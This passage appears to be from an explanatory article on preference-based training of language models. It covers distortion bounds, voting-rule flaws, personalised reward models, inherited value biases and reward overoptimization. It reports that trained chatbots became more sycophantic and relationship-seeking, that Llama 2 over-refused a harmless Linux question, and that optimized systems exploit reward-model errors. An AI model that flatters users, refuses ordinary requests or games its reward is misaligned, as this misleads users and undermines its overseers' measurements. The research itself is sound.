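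The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF. In half of the dataset raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each came with one safe answer and one harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful:

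| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both halves, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both halves, judged by the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows are for the version with evenly spaced scores. Judging each answer by the first percentile of its score range, near the bottom, roughly halved the standard model's failure rate. Judging by the average raised it, so the improvement came from the pessimistic rule. The models' scores also reflected the mix of two aims in the data. In the mean-and-variance version, the text of an answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half,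 but only 53% on the two halves combined.

Pessimism makes sense for harmful answers, where one serious objection should count for a lot, but less sense for poems, because it would rank a poem that half the readers love and half dislike below one that everybody finds tolerable. It also doesn't fix the 60/40 example. With k = 20, A wins 53% of comparisons, and the mean-and-variance model can reproduce that figure only by giving A the higher mean. A single win rate isn't enough to determine which output has the wider range.

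### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average value a training method can lose in this way. They divide the highest average value any system could achieve by the trained system's average value. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio across all possible user populations. In the 60/40 example with k = 20, a system that always writes A has a ratio of 0.66/0.40, or 1.65. The analysis assumes that values lie between 0 and 1, all users have the same k, and data is unlimited.

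If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is very close to k/2 once k reaches 5 or so. The proof constructs a population whose choices reveal nothing. For k = 20, suppose about 9% of users value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 91% value the special output at 0 and all others at 0.01. The small group is always sure and the large group barely leans, and the two effects cancel, so every pair of outputs splits the population 50:50. The special output has an average value of 0.091 and each of the others has 0.009, a tenfold difference. No method can tell which output is special, and with a great many outputs a guess is almost sure to miss it.

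When users supply two or more comparisons, a method could look for patterns in each person's answers, but the same lower bound still applies to any method that rarely picks an output that loses a majority vote against every other output. Most voting rules considered sensible, including the Borda rule, have that property.

Standard training has weaker guarantees than the floor would allow. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so the same results cover both:

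| Method | Distortion if the system can move any distance from the base policy | Distortion if the distance is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, one comparison per user | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about k and k²/4 for large k | can grow exponentially with k |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about k/2 | about k/2 |

The exponential result needs a special construction with three outputs. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 1/k and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. The comparisons include c tens of thousands of times as often as a or b, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how each does against c. Both nearly always lose, but the minority's votes can give b slightly more wins than a. With k = 10, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 is enough. Output c has the highest score, but the base policy almost never writes it, and the limit on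 distance from the base policy keeps it that way. Training then favours b, with an average value of 0.0002, over a, with an average value of about 0.1.

### Training without a single score

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a system without giving each output its own score. It treats training as a game between two systems. Each system answers the same prompt, and the payoff depends on how likely a random user is to prefer one answer to the other. The goal is a system that no rival beats more than half the time. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single output meets this standard, but a system that chooses among the three with suitable probabilities does. With no limit on how far the system can move from the base policy, this method is a voting rule known as maximal lotteries.

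Gölz and colleagues show in a few lines why the method reaches the k/2 floor. The choice curve is S-shaped, but straight lines can bound it. For any outputs x and y,

P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ k · (L · average value of x − ℓ · average value of y)

Here L is 1/4, the slope of the basic S-curve at its centre, and ℓ is the slope of the straight line from the centre to the point where the value difference is 1. Let x come from the Nash-trained system and y from the best system within the same distance of the base policy. The best system is one of the rivals, so it beats the Nash-trained system at most half the time, which makes the left side at least zero on average. The Nash-trained system's average value is therefore at least ℓ/L times the best system's, and L/ℓ equals the floor given above.

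RLHF compares outputs by how they do against random rivals, not directly against the best system, so its proof has to use the approximation twice, and its upper bound is the square of the floor. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a user who picks the worst possible output over the best one 1% of the time, which corresponds to a k of about 4.6. At that k, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34, and RLHF with no limit on distance guarantees at most the square of that, about 5.5.

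Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it doesn't always give a better result. In the 60/40 example with k = 20, it also chooses A, because there are only two outputs and A wins most comparisons. In the colour example it chooses blue, which is worse than red on average if the blue supporters like red almost as much. The method handles cycles and unbalanced data well, but it can't recover how strongly people feel when their choices don't show it.

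### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A lower bound on distortion means that a smaller loss can't be guaranteed, but it doesn't show how often a loss that large occurs. The k/2 lower bound comes from a very unusual population, in which nearly everyone gets almost nothing from any output. For k = 20 the bound is 10, while the 60/40 example, which was also designed to show the problem, has a ratio of 1.65. The upper bounds are more informative about practice because they hold for every population that fits the assumptions. But nobody knows k for real raters, who surely differ from one another, and the analysis considers one prompt at a time.

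Later work has also weakened the case against RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the outputs that people compare and the outputs that the base policy produces. In a representative case, the distortion of a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards grows in proportion to k times the size of the mismatch on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to k, which matches the best possible guarantee. The paper concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users differ.

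The source of the comparisons therefore matters. A developer who draws both outputs from the base policy has little mismatch, but there may be a lot when training on Arena votes or on PRISM, where the answers came from many other models.

Researchers rarely measure the loss directly, because they would need to know how much people value each output. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each training participant's ratings into one simulated comparison, trained a system on the comparisons and tested it with other people's ratings. They measured the results for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they divided the value of the best fixed mix of coffees by the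 value of what the trained system served.

Nash learning gave the worst-off group an average ratio of 1.28. People always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so k was infinite and there was no theoretical guarantee, but the loss was still moderate. However, serving the four coffees equally at random did better for the worst-off group, with a ratio of 1.12. Training on everyone's choices had made the average outcome better for the population but worse for several groups. A new method that learns which mix to serve to each combination of groups reduced the worst ratio to 1.08.

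These figures are probably weak evidence about chatbots. All the systems had to stay fairly close to an equal mix of the four coffees, which limited how badly any of them could do. The researchers also chose the groups by judgement, partly after looking at a sample of the data, and didn't test standard RLHF. In a second study, on six explanations of why the sky is blue, the worst ratio was 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.07 with the group method, but a language model playing various personas supplied the ratings.

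### Other problems that come with voting

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, and its researchers have catalogued the weaknesses of voting rules for centuries. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-training objective amounts to a collective decision rule and so has that rule's weaknesses.

Under the Borda rule, adding near-copies of an option can change which option wins. In the colour example, red beats blue by 7 wins to 6. If three more shades of blue join the list, and people choose among the blues at random, blue wins 13.5 of 25 comparisons on average and red wins 13, even though nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce near-copies, since one answer can appear in dozens of paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives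 less weight to outputs in crowded regions, so that adding a paraphrase barely changes the scores. The correction requires a measure of how similar two texts are, and developers have to decide what counts as similar. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research in this area still treats outputs as unrelated candidates.

Raters who want to influence a chatbot could also vote tactically. If the three blue supporters falsely choose green over red, red drops to 4 wins, green rises to 5 and blue comes first with 6.

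Halpern and colleagues also report a failure that ordinary voting rules don't have. A real reward model can't score each output independently, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model that adds up weighted features of the text can score output B above output A even though every rater preferred A. This can happen when the other comparisons pull the shared weights in a different direction. Raters rarely agree completely, but the result shows that the Borda theorem describes an ideal case that a trained network may not match.

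How developers prepare the data can also change the rule. Many collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. The scores then rank outputs by how many rivals each beats by majority, so blue wins in the colour example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if only one person labels each pair. But the majority is then just that one person, so if a red supporter judges red against blue, red wins that pair whatever the other four people think.

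### A score for each person

The obvious solution is to stop pooling people's preferences. In the 60/40 example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority yields an average value of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for giving everyone B and 0.40 for giving everyone A. To do this, the system would need to know which group each user belongs to.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether personal training works for the people whose preferences it uses. They brought back 530 participants from the original PRISM study, from 52 countries, about two years after those people had rated answers. Each participant compared four systems:

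- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had general preference training
- the same model after DPO on the pooled PRISM ratings
- the same model after a personalised form of DPO, which learns a short numerical code for each participant and places it before the prompt
- a Llama model whose instructions described the participant, using either demographic details or a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings

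Participants didn't know which system was which. They held four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent the same opening message to all four systems, picked the best reply, continued talking with each system, then ranked and rated all four.

| System | Picked after the first reply | Final rating compared with the original model |
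|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Personal description in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled training therefore achieved about three quarters of the rating gain that personalised training did. The remaining difference of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale was statistically significant, but the difference in how often each system came top of the final ranking was not. Participants were hypothetically willing to pay 10 cents a week more for the personalised system than for the pooled one, a difference of borderline significance. Chen, Zheng and Zhu similarly found that personal information gave a small predictive gain in the original PRISM data.

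Describing the user in the instructions made replies less popular with participants, but mostly because those systems wrote shorter answers. Their first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 355 for the two trained ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick a reply by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of pooled training shrank considerably, while personalised training kept a significant lead over the original model. Personal data may therefore have improved replies in some way other than making them longer, even if the total gain was small.

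Training also changed the style of the systems' replies. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained systems scored 0.50 points higher than the two untrained ones on sycophancy (excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement) and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and encouraging an emotional connection). They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity and slightly lower on being opinionated. Repeated scoring gave very similar results, so the scores are consistent, but people might not agree with them.

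Participants rewarded all three of the traits that rose. With length and the other traits held equal, one more point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplied by how much each trait changed, these figures suggest that specificity contributed roughly 2.2 rating points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. On this estimate, specificity, which most people would endorse, contributed the most, but sycophancy and relationship-seeking together contributed nearly as much. The comparison groups the two trained systems together, so it doesn't show whether personal training encourages sycophancy more than pooled training does.

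### Why short histories say little about personal taste

PRISM has far more information about each person than most preference datasets, but still not much. The average participant gave 46 ratings, many of them for answers to the same message. If a reader picks a playful answer over a plain one in 60% of 25 choices, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a reader with no preference could easily produce the same record. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 100 such choices. Real answers also differ in many ways at once, and a reader who likes playful poems may not want playful tax advice.

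Making a single score is also harder because individuals are inconsistent. PRISM-X participants rated and ranked the same four conversations within minutes, and the conversation they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Even a perfect model of a person's tastes couldn't predict their choices much more reliably than the person repeats them.

Personalised methods make up for having few ratings from each person by sharing information between people. In PRISM-X, each participant's code is a weighted mixture of components shared by the whole group, so the participant's ratings are needed only to set the weights. This works well for common tastes. Someone with unusual tastes is harder to represent, because there may be no combination of the shared components that fits, and a few ratings may not be enough to find the best one.

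Short histories are one possible reason for the small gain, but participants may also have wanted similar things from a chatbot. Pooled training can also adapt to people indirectly, because a prompt contains clues about the person who wrote it. For example, a reward model trained on everyone's choices can learn that people who ask for silly poems like them. The ratings were also two years old, so preferences may have changed, although 92% of participants said that their earlier written description of what they wanted still held. PRISM-X can't separate these explanations.

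Researchers often test personalised systems on simulated users because human data is scarce, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and written statements about their values and how AI should behave. GPT-4o identified the person's favourite system 40% of the time when it was shown their actual conversations, and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% by guessing. The simulations reproduced the average ranking of the systems well, which requires no personal information.

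Developers may be able to learn about a population without learning each person's tastes. Halpern and colleagues point out that a 50:50 split between two outputs could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions. One choice from each person can't distinguish these cases, but a second choice from the same person can help, because indifferent people often switch and people with strong preferences rarely do. Under certain assumptions about how values relate to the features of an output, two comparisons per person are enough to learn a population's mix of tastes. Developers could then train several systems for different tastes, or find the single output that people value most on average. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

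Personal scores don't help when several people have to share one output. The teacher reads one goldfish poem to the whole class, even if the system knows what each child likes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this situation, assuming that each person's values are known and are a weighted sum of an output's features. They describe a system by how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average. Each person's benefit is then a weighted sum of those changes, which makes it fairly easy to compute the system with the highest average benefit, or the best one on average that doesn't harm any person or group by more than a set amount. They also show that following the preferences of one randomly chosen person gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. The mathematics doesn't determine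 which of these rules is fairest, or how much harm to a few people is justified by a gain for the rest.

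## What a reward model learns besides the ratings

The ratings used to train a reward model cover a tiny share of possible texts, and many scoring rules fit them equally well. The ratings therefore don't determine how the model scores other texts, even if one person supplied them all and was perfectly consistent.

Suppose that in every goldfish pair the winning poem is both rhymed and cheerful and the losing poem is neither. A simple reward model gives one weight to rhyme and one to cheerfulness, and a total gap of 1 point fits the choices best. The choices don't determine how to divide that point, because the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Each training step therefore changes both weights by the same amount. A model that starts with 0.8 for rhyme and 0 for cheerfulness ends with 0.9 and 0.1, while a model that starts with those weights swapped ends with 0.1 and 0.9. Both predict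 the recorded choices equally well. But if the teacher has to choose between a gloomy rhymed poem and a cheerful unrhymed one, the first model predicts a 69% chance of the rhymed poem and the second predicts 31%. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which prediction is better, because the teacher would have to judge poems that have only one of the two traits.

Developers build real reward models on instruction-tuned language models, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes, so every part except the new output layer starts with what the network learned in earlier training.

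### Scoring every token as an answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They recorded the score each model gave to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary when that token was the answer. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2. All ten models ranked well on RewardBench, a widely used public test of reward-model accuracy.

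Two of the models came from the same developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that training for harmlessness lowered the scores of the words themselves because they appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers, but they didn't test this.

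Most tokens scored close together near the bottom of the range, and a few scored far higher. In eight of the ten models, scores also differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, this asymmetry reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal clearly. Christian and colleagues compare this to people, who pay more attention to merits when choosing a holiday and to drawbacks when cancelling one. They suggest that reward models may distinguish poorly between bad answers and very bad ones because developers ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse. This is a guess, because the experiment changed the question put to the reward models, not the one put to raters.

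The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with choices from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people made 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and concepts. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the site's users, and 0.55 between two reward models. The users ranked the universe first, but its average rank across the reward models was about 320th. "Unconditional love" scored highest on five reward models, and "Sports bra" scored highest on another. The site's users are not a representative sample and they saw pictures, so a reward model whose ranking differs from theirs isn't necessarily wrong. The differences between reward models matter more, because developers often treat the models as interchangeable.

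One-word answers are also very unlike the long answers that reward models train on. Ratings constrain the scores least in such cases, so the test is good at exposing a model's starting point, but it is a weaker guide to how much that starting point affects the score of an ordinary answer.

### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether the split between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. They again used ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, and asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They sorted the answers with two word lists that psychologists compiled and validated. One list covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love",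 "family", "friendship"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing". The difference was of medium size, but both groups averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

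The pattern reversed for "the worst thing". A model that simply gave higher scores to agency words would have done so for both questions. On the second list, only words about care clearly showed this reversal. Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between the two families for both questions, so those differences may have little to do with values.

The researchers then examined the language models on which the reward models were built. Llama 3.2 3B assigned relatively high probabilities to agency nouns as answers, and Gemma 2 2B to communion nouns. The split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it was present before anyone trained a reward model.

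### Probabilities as a hidden reward

A pair of language models can also be treated as a reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the trained system π gives the reward that produced it:

r(y) = (1/β) · log(π(y) / π_base(y)) + a constant

In the earlier example with β = 1, training raised poem A from 50% to 73% and lowered poem B from 50% to 27%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1 point, the original gap in reward. Someone who has only the two sets of probabilities can therefore recover the reward. The same algebra works for two models with separate histories, as long as both can produce the same outputs. Christian and colleagues used it to ask what reward would have turned Gemma into Llama. The more readily Llama uses a word compared with Gemma, the higher that word's hidden reward.

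The log ratio of two models' probabilities can give a high score to a word that neither model is likely to say. A word with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama scores 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This reduces the rare word's score to about 0.0000035, while a word with a probability of 60% in Gemma and 10% in Llama scores −0.63. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure ranked those ten words highest.

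A scoring method applied to a small Gemma and a small Llama gave "Freedom" the highest score of the 85,517 tokens they share. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

If developers use Llama for both the reward model and the system being trained, a leaning of this kind can enter the trained system through both r and π_base. The penalty for moving away from the base policy then helps preserve the leaning.

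### How much preference data it takes to remove a leaning

Christian and colleagues tested whether ratings could remove the difference by training their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. They used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset and between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback, which doesn't overlap with it. They scored the whole vocabulary again every 1,000 training steps.

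On the Skywork data, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model came to give higher scores to words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one to words such as "families". The source of the data made little difference, but the gap became small only with about 100,000 pairs. This fits the poem example, since a larger dataset is likely to include more pairs in which one of two usually linked features appears without the other.

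In other cases, the differences persisted. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model remained after training on 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from other developers still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the language model's original abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

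The experiments used a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, so full training might remove more of the difference. They also didn't test whether training chatbots against these reward models changes the chatbots' answers. Neither leaning is an error, since love and freedom are both reasonable answers. But a developer who picks a base model for its speed or test results also gets its leanings, probably without knowing what they are.

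### Whose opinions score well

Yang compared the scores given by seven open reward models with people's opinions. One source of these opinions was a set of 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. For each question, Yang converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages that add up to 100, then measured how close these were to each group's answers.

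The overall match depended mostly on the reward model. On questions from PRISM, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the seven models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US surveys. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched.

This consistency may partly come from the method. If a reward model gives four survey answers nearly equal scores, the conversion turns them into about 25% each, which looks closer to the opinions of an evenly split group than to those of a group that mostly agrees. Groups with more divided opinions could therefore rank well with every weak reward model, even if none of the models favours their views.

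Yang also added a description of a demographic group to the prompt. This barely changed the scores, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description. Developers therefore can't assume that telling a reward model whose opinions to represent will correct its perspective. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and some were small, so newer ones may respond differently.

### Stereotypes that cancel out

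Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, studied 27 reward models, five of them in detail. One of their tests, StereoSet, offers two plausible continuations of a text, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Skywork-8B, a leading model built on Llama, scored the stereotype higher in 51% of pairs, which looks almost neutral. The separate categories were less balanced:

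| Type of stereotype | Pairs in which Skywork-8B scored the stereotype higher |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

The religion figure is uncertain because there were only 78 religion pairs. Of 16 models trained specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite.

Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five models, but it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it favoured the relevant sentence in about 87% of pairs, and its preference for anti-stereotypes disappeared, so at least part of the result depended on how the test presented the task.

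In a separate test with male and female versions of the same sentences, Skywork-8B favoured the male version 73% of the time, while two of the other models favoured the female version. The five models had partly overlapping preference data, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the direction of the bias largely to individual training runs. For race and religion, models with higher RewardBench scores avoided stereotypes more, but this link disappeared within families of models built on the same base, so the choice of base model seems to matter, as with agency and communion.

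### What accuracy on held-out pairs measures

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs held out of its training, which is the share of those pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra report that this accuracy often peaks at 60–75%.

That accuracy range could be close to the best possible. If 73 of 100 raters choose poem A, a model that always predicts A is right 73% of the time, and no model can do better without information about the raters. A model with 73% accuracy could therefore be excellent if the raters were divided, or mediocre if they mostly agreed.

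Some of a reward model's apparent errors may also be errors in the labels. In *SEAL* (2024), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues found that a reward model still disagreed with the labels on 26% of preference pairs after training on them. It disagreed on 18% of all pairs both before and after training. A language model that judged those pairs agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% for pairs on which the reward model had matched the label both times. The labels may have been wrong, or the two models may have misjudged the same pairs.

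Public benchmarks reduce this noise by using answers whose quality is easier to establish. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts that test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions and staying on topic. Most come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. A smaller category uses prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model doesn't strongly favour one of them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. These tests mostly measure whether a reward model recognises a correct or acceptable answer, which is different from predicting what people like. Accuracy on creative writing needs separate tests.

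### Why higher accuracy may not produce a better system

Lambert and Calandra named the wider problem objective mismatch. The term comes from a branch of robotics and control research in which a program learns to predict its surroundings and uses those predictions to act. The most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best actions. In preference-based training, developers often assume that a reward model that fits its data well will produce a good trained system, and that a rising reward score means better results on other tests. In one of their examples, the chatbot Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program.

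How well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts results depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses (best-of-N sampling) on tasks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train a system by reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good systems. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the system being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark focused on personal preferences tracks the results of both methods better than other benchmarks.

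Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of the difference between the two methods. Unlike best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, reinforcement learning needs noticeable gaps between the scores of outputs that the system already tends to write. In a simplified system with one adjustable number for each output, the first training step changes that number in proportion to

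π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

If all the likely goldfish poems have almost the same score, the difference in brackets is close to zero for each of them and the system barely changes, even if the scores rank the poems perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold.

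In experiments that used an existing reward model in place of human judgment, a perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its scores for different responses improved a language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even training on the existing model itself was slower than training on one of its imperfect copies. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner and could make the results worse.

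A reward model's accuracy also depended on whose answers it was tested on. A reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs of such answers, but on only 59% of pairs written by the system it was meant to train. A reward model trained only on that system's own answers was right on 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of the system's own. On a benchmark made of other models' answers, the reward model less suited to training the system would have looked much better.

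These findings are a reason to build the reward model on the same base model as the system, or at least to train it on that system's outputs. But a shared base also lets a leaning inherited from pretraining enter twice, through the system and through the reward model. This may make training more effective while also making the system's values depend more on its pretraining.

Generative reward models with similar accuracy can have very different effects on the models they train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The accuracy of the two reward models differed by less than 1 percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily with both, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

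Lai and colleagues describe reward models that reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In their illustration, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A system trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

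The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, though it is plausible. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the system it trained, which could have helped. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them, so a reward model could lose marks for a sound reason missing from Gemini's explanation. Reward models that Lai and colleagues trained themselves provide better evidence. Training Qwen3-14B only to reach the right verdict raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40% to 47%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29%. Systems trained with the resulting reward models also did better on tests of science, programming and following instructions.

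## How training against the score enlarges its errors

A reward model can score nearly every poem a system usually writes correctly and still be wrong about the ones that training makes more common. A poem can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so selecting for high scores favours both good poems and overrated ones.

### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

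Suppose a goldfish poem's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero across all the poems the base policy writes. With best-of-N and N = 16, the winning poem scores about 2.5 points above average, with 1.25 points coming from quality and 1.25 from error.

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Choosing the poem with the highest score partly selects for error in the score, but the winning poem is still better than average, and it keeps improving as N grows.

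Quality can fall when the reward model badly misjudges a rare kind of output. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A similar model might give its top score to any poem that opens with an apology. If the base policy wrote one such poem in 1,000, a test on ordinary pairs would hardly ever include one, so the model's measured accuracy could be excellent. Best-of-16 would pick an apologetic poem 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always.

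### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a system can train against a score before its true quality falls. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores while tracking the gold model's score.

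The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. This decline is called reward overoptimization. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each training method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly errors erode it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

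They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. In their reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on distance from the base policy acted only like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, although they warn that this might depend on their settings.

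The gold model's labels contained no contradictions or disagreements between raters, so the experiment measured only the errors made in learning from the labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any difference between the labels and what people want would add further error.

### What later work has changed

The same pattern appears without a conventional reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with DPO, sometimes before the first pass through the data was complete. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found similar declines when the reward came from written grading criteria. In one medical training run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

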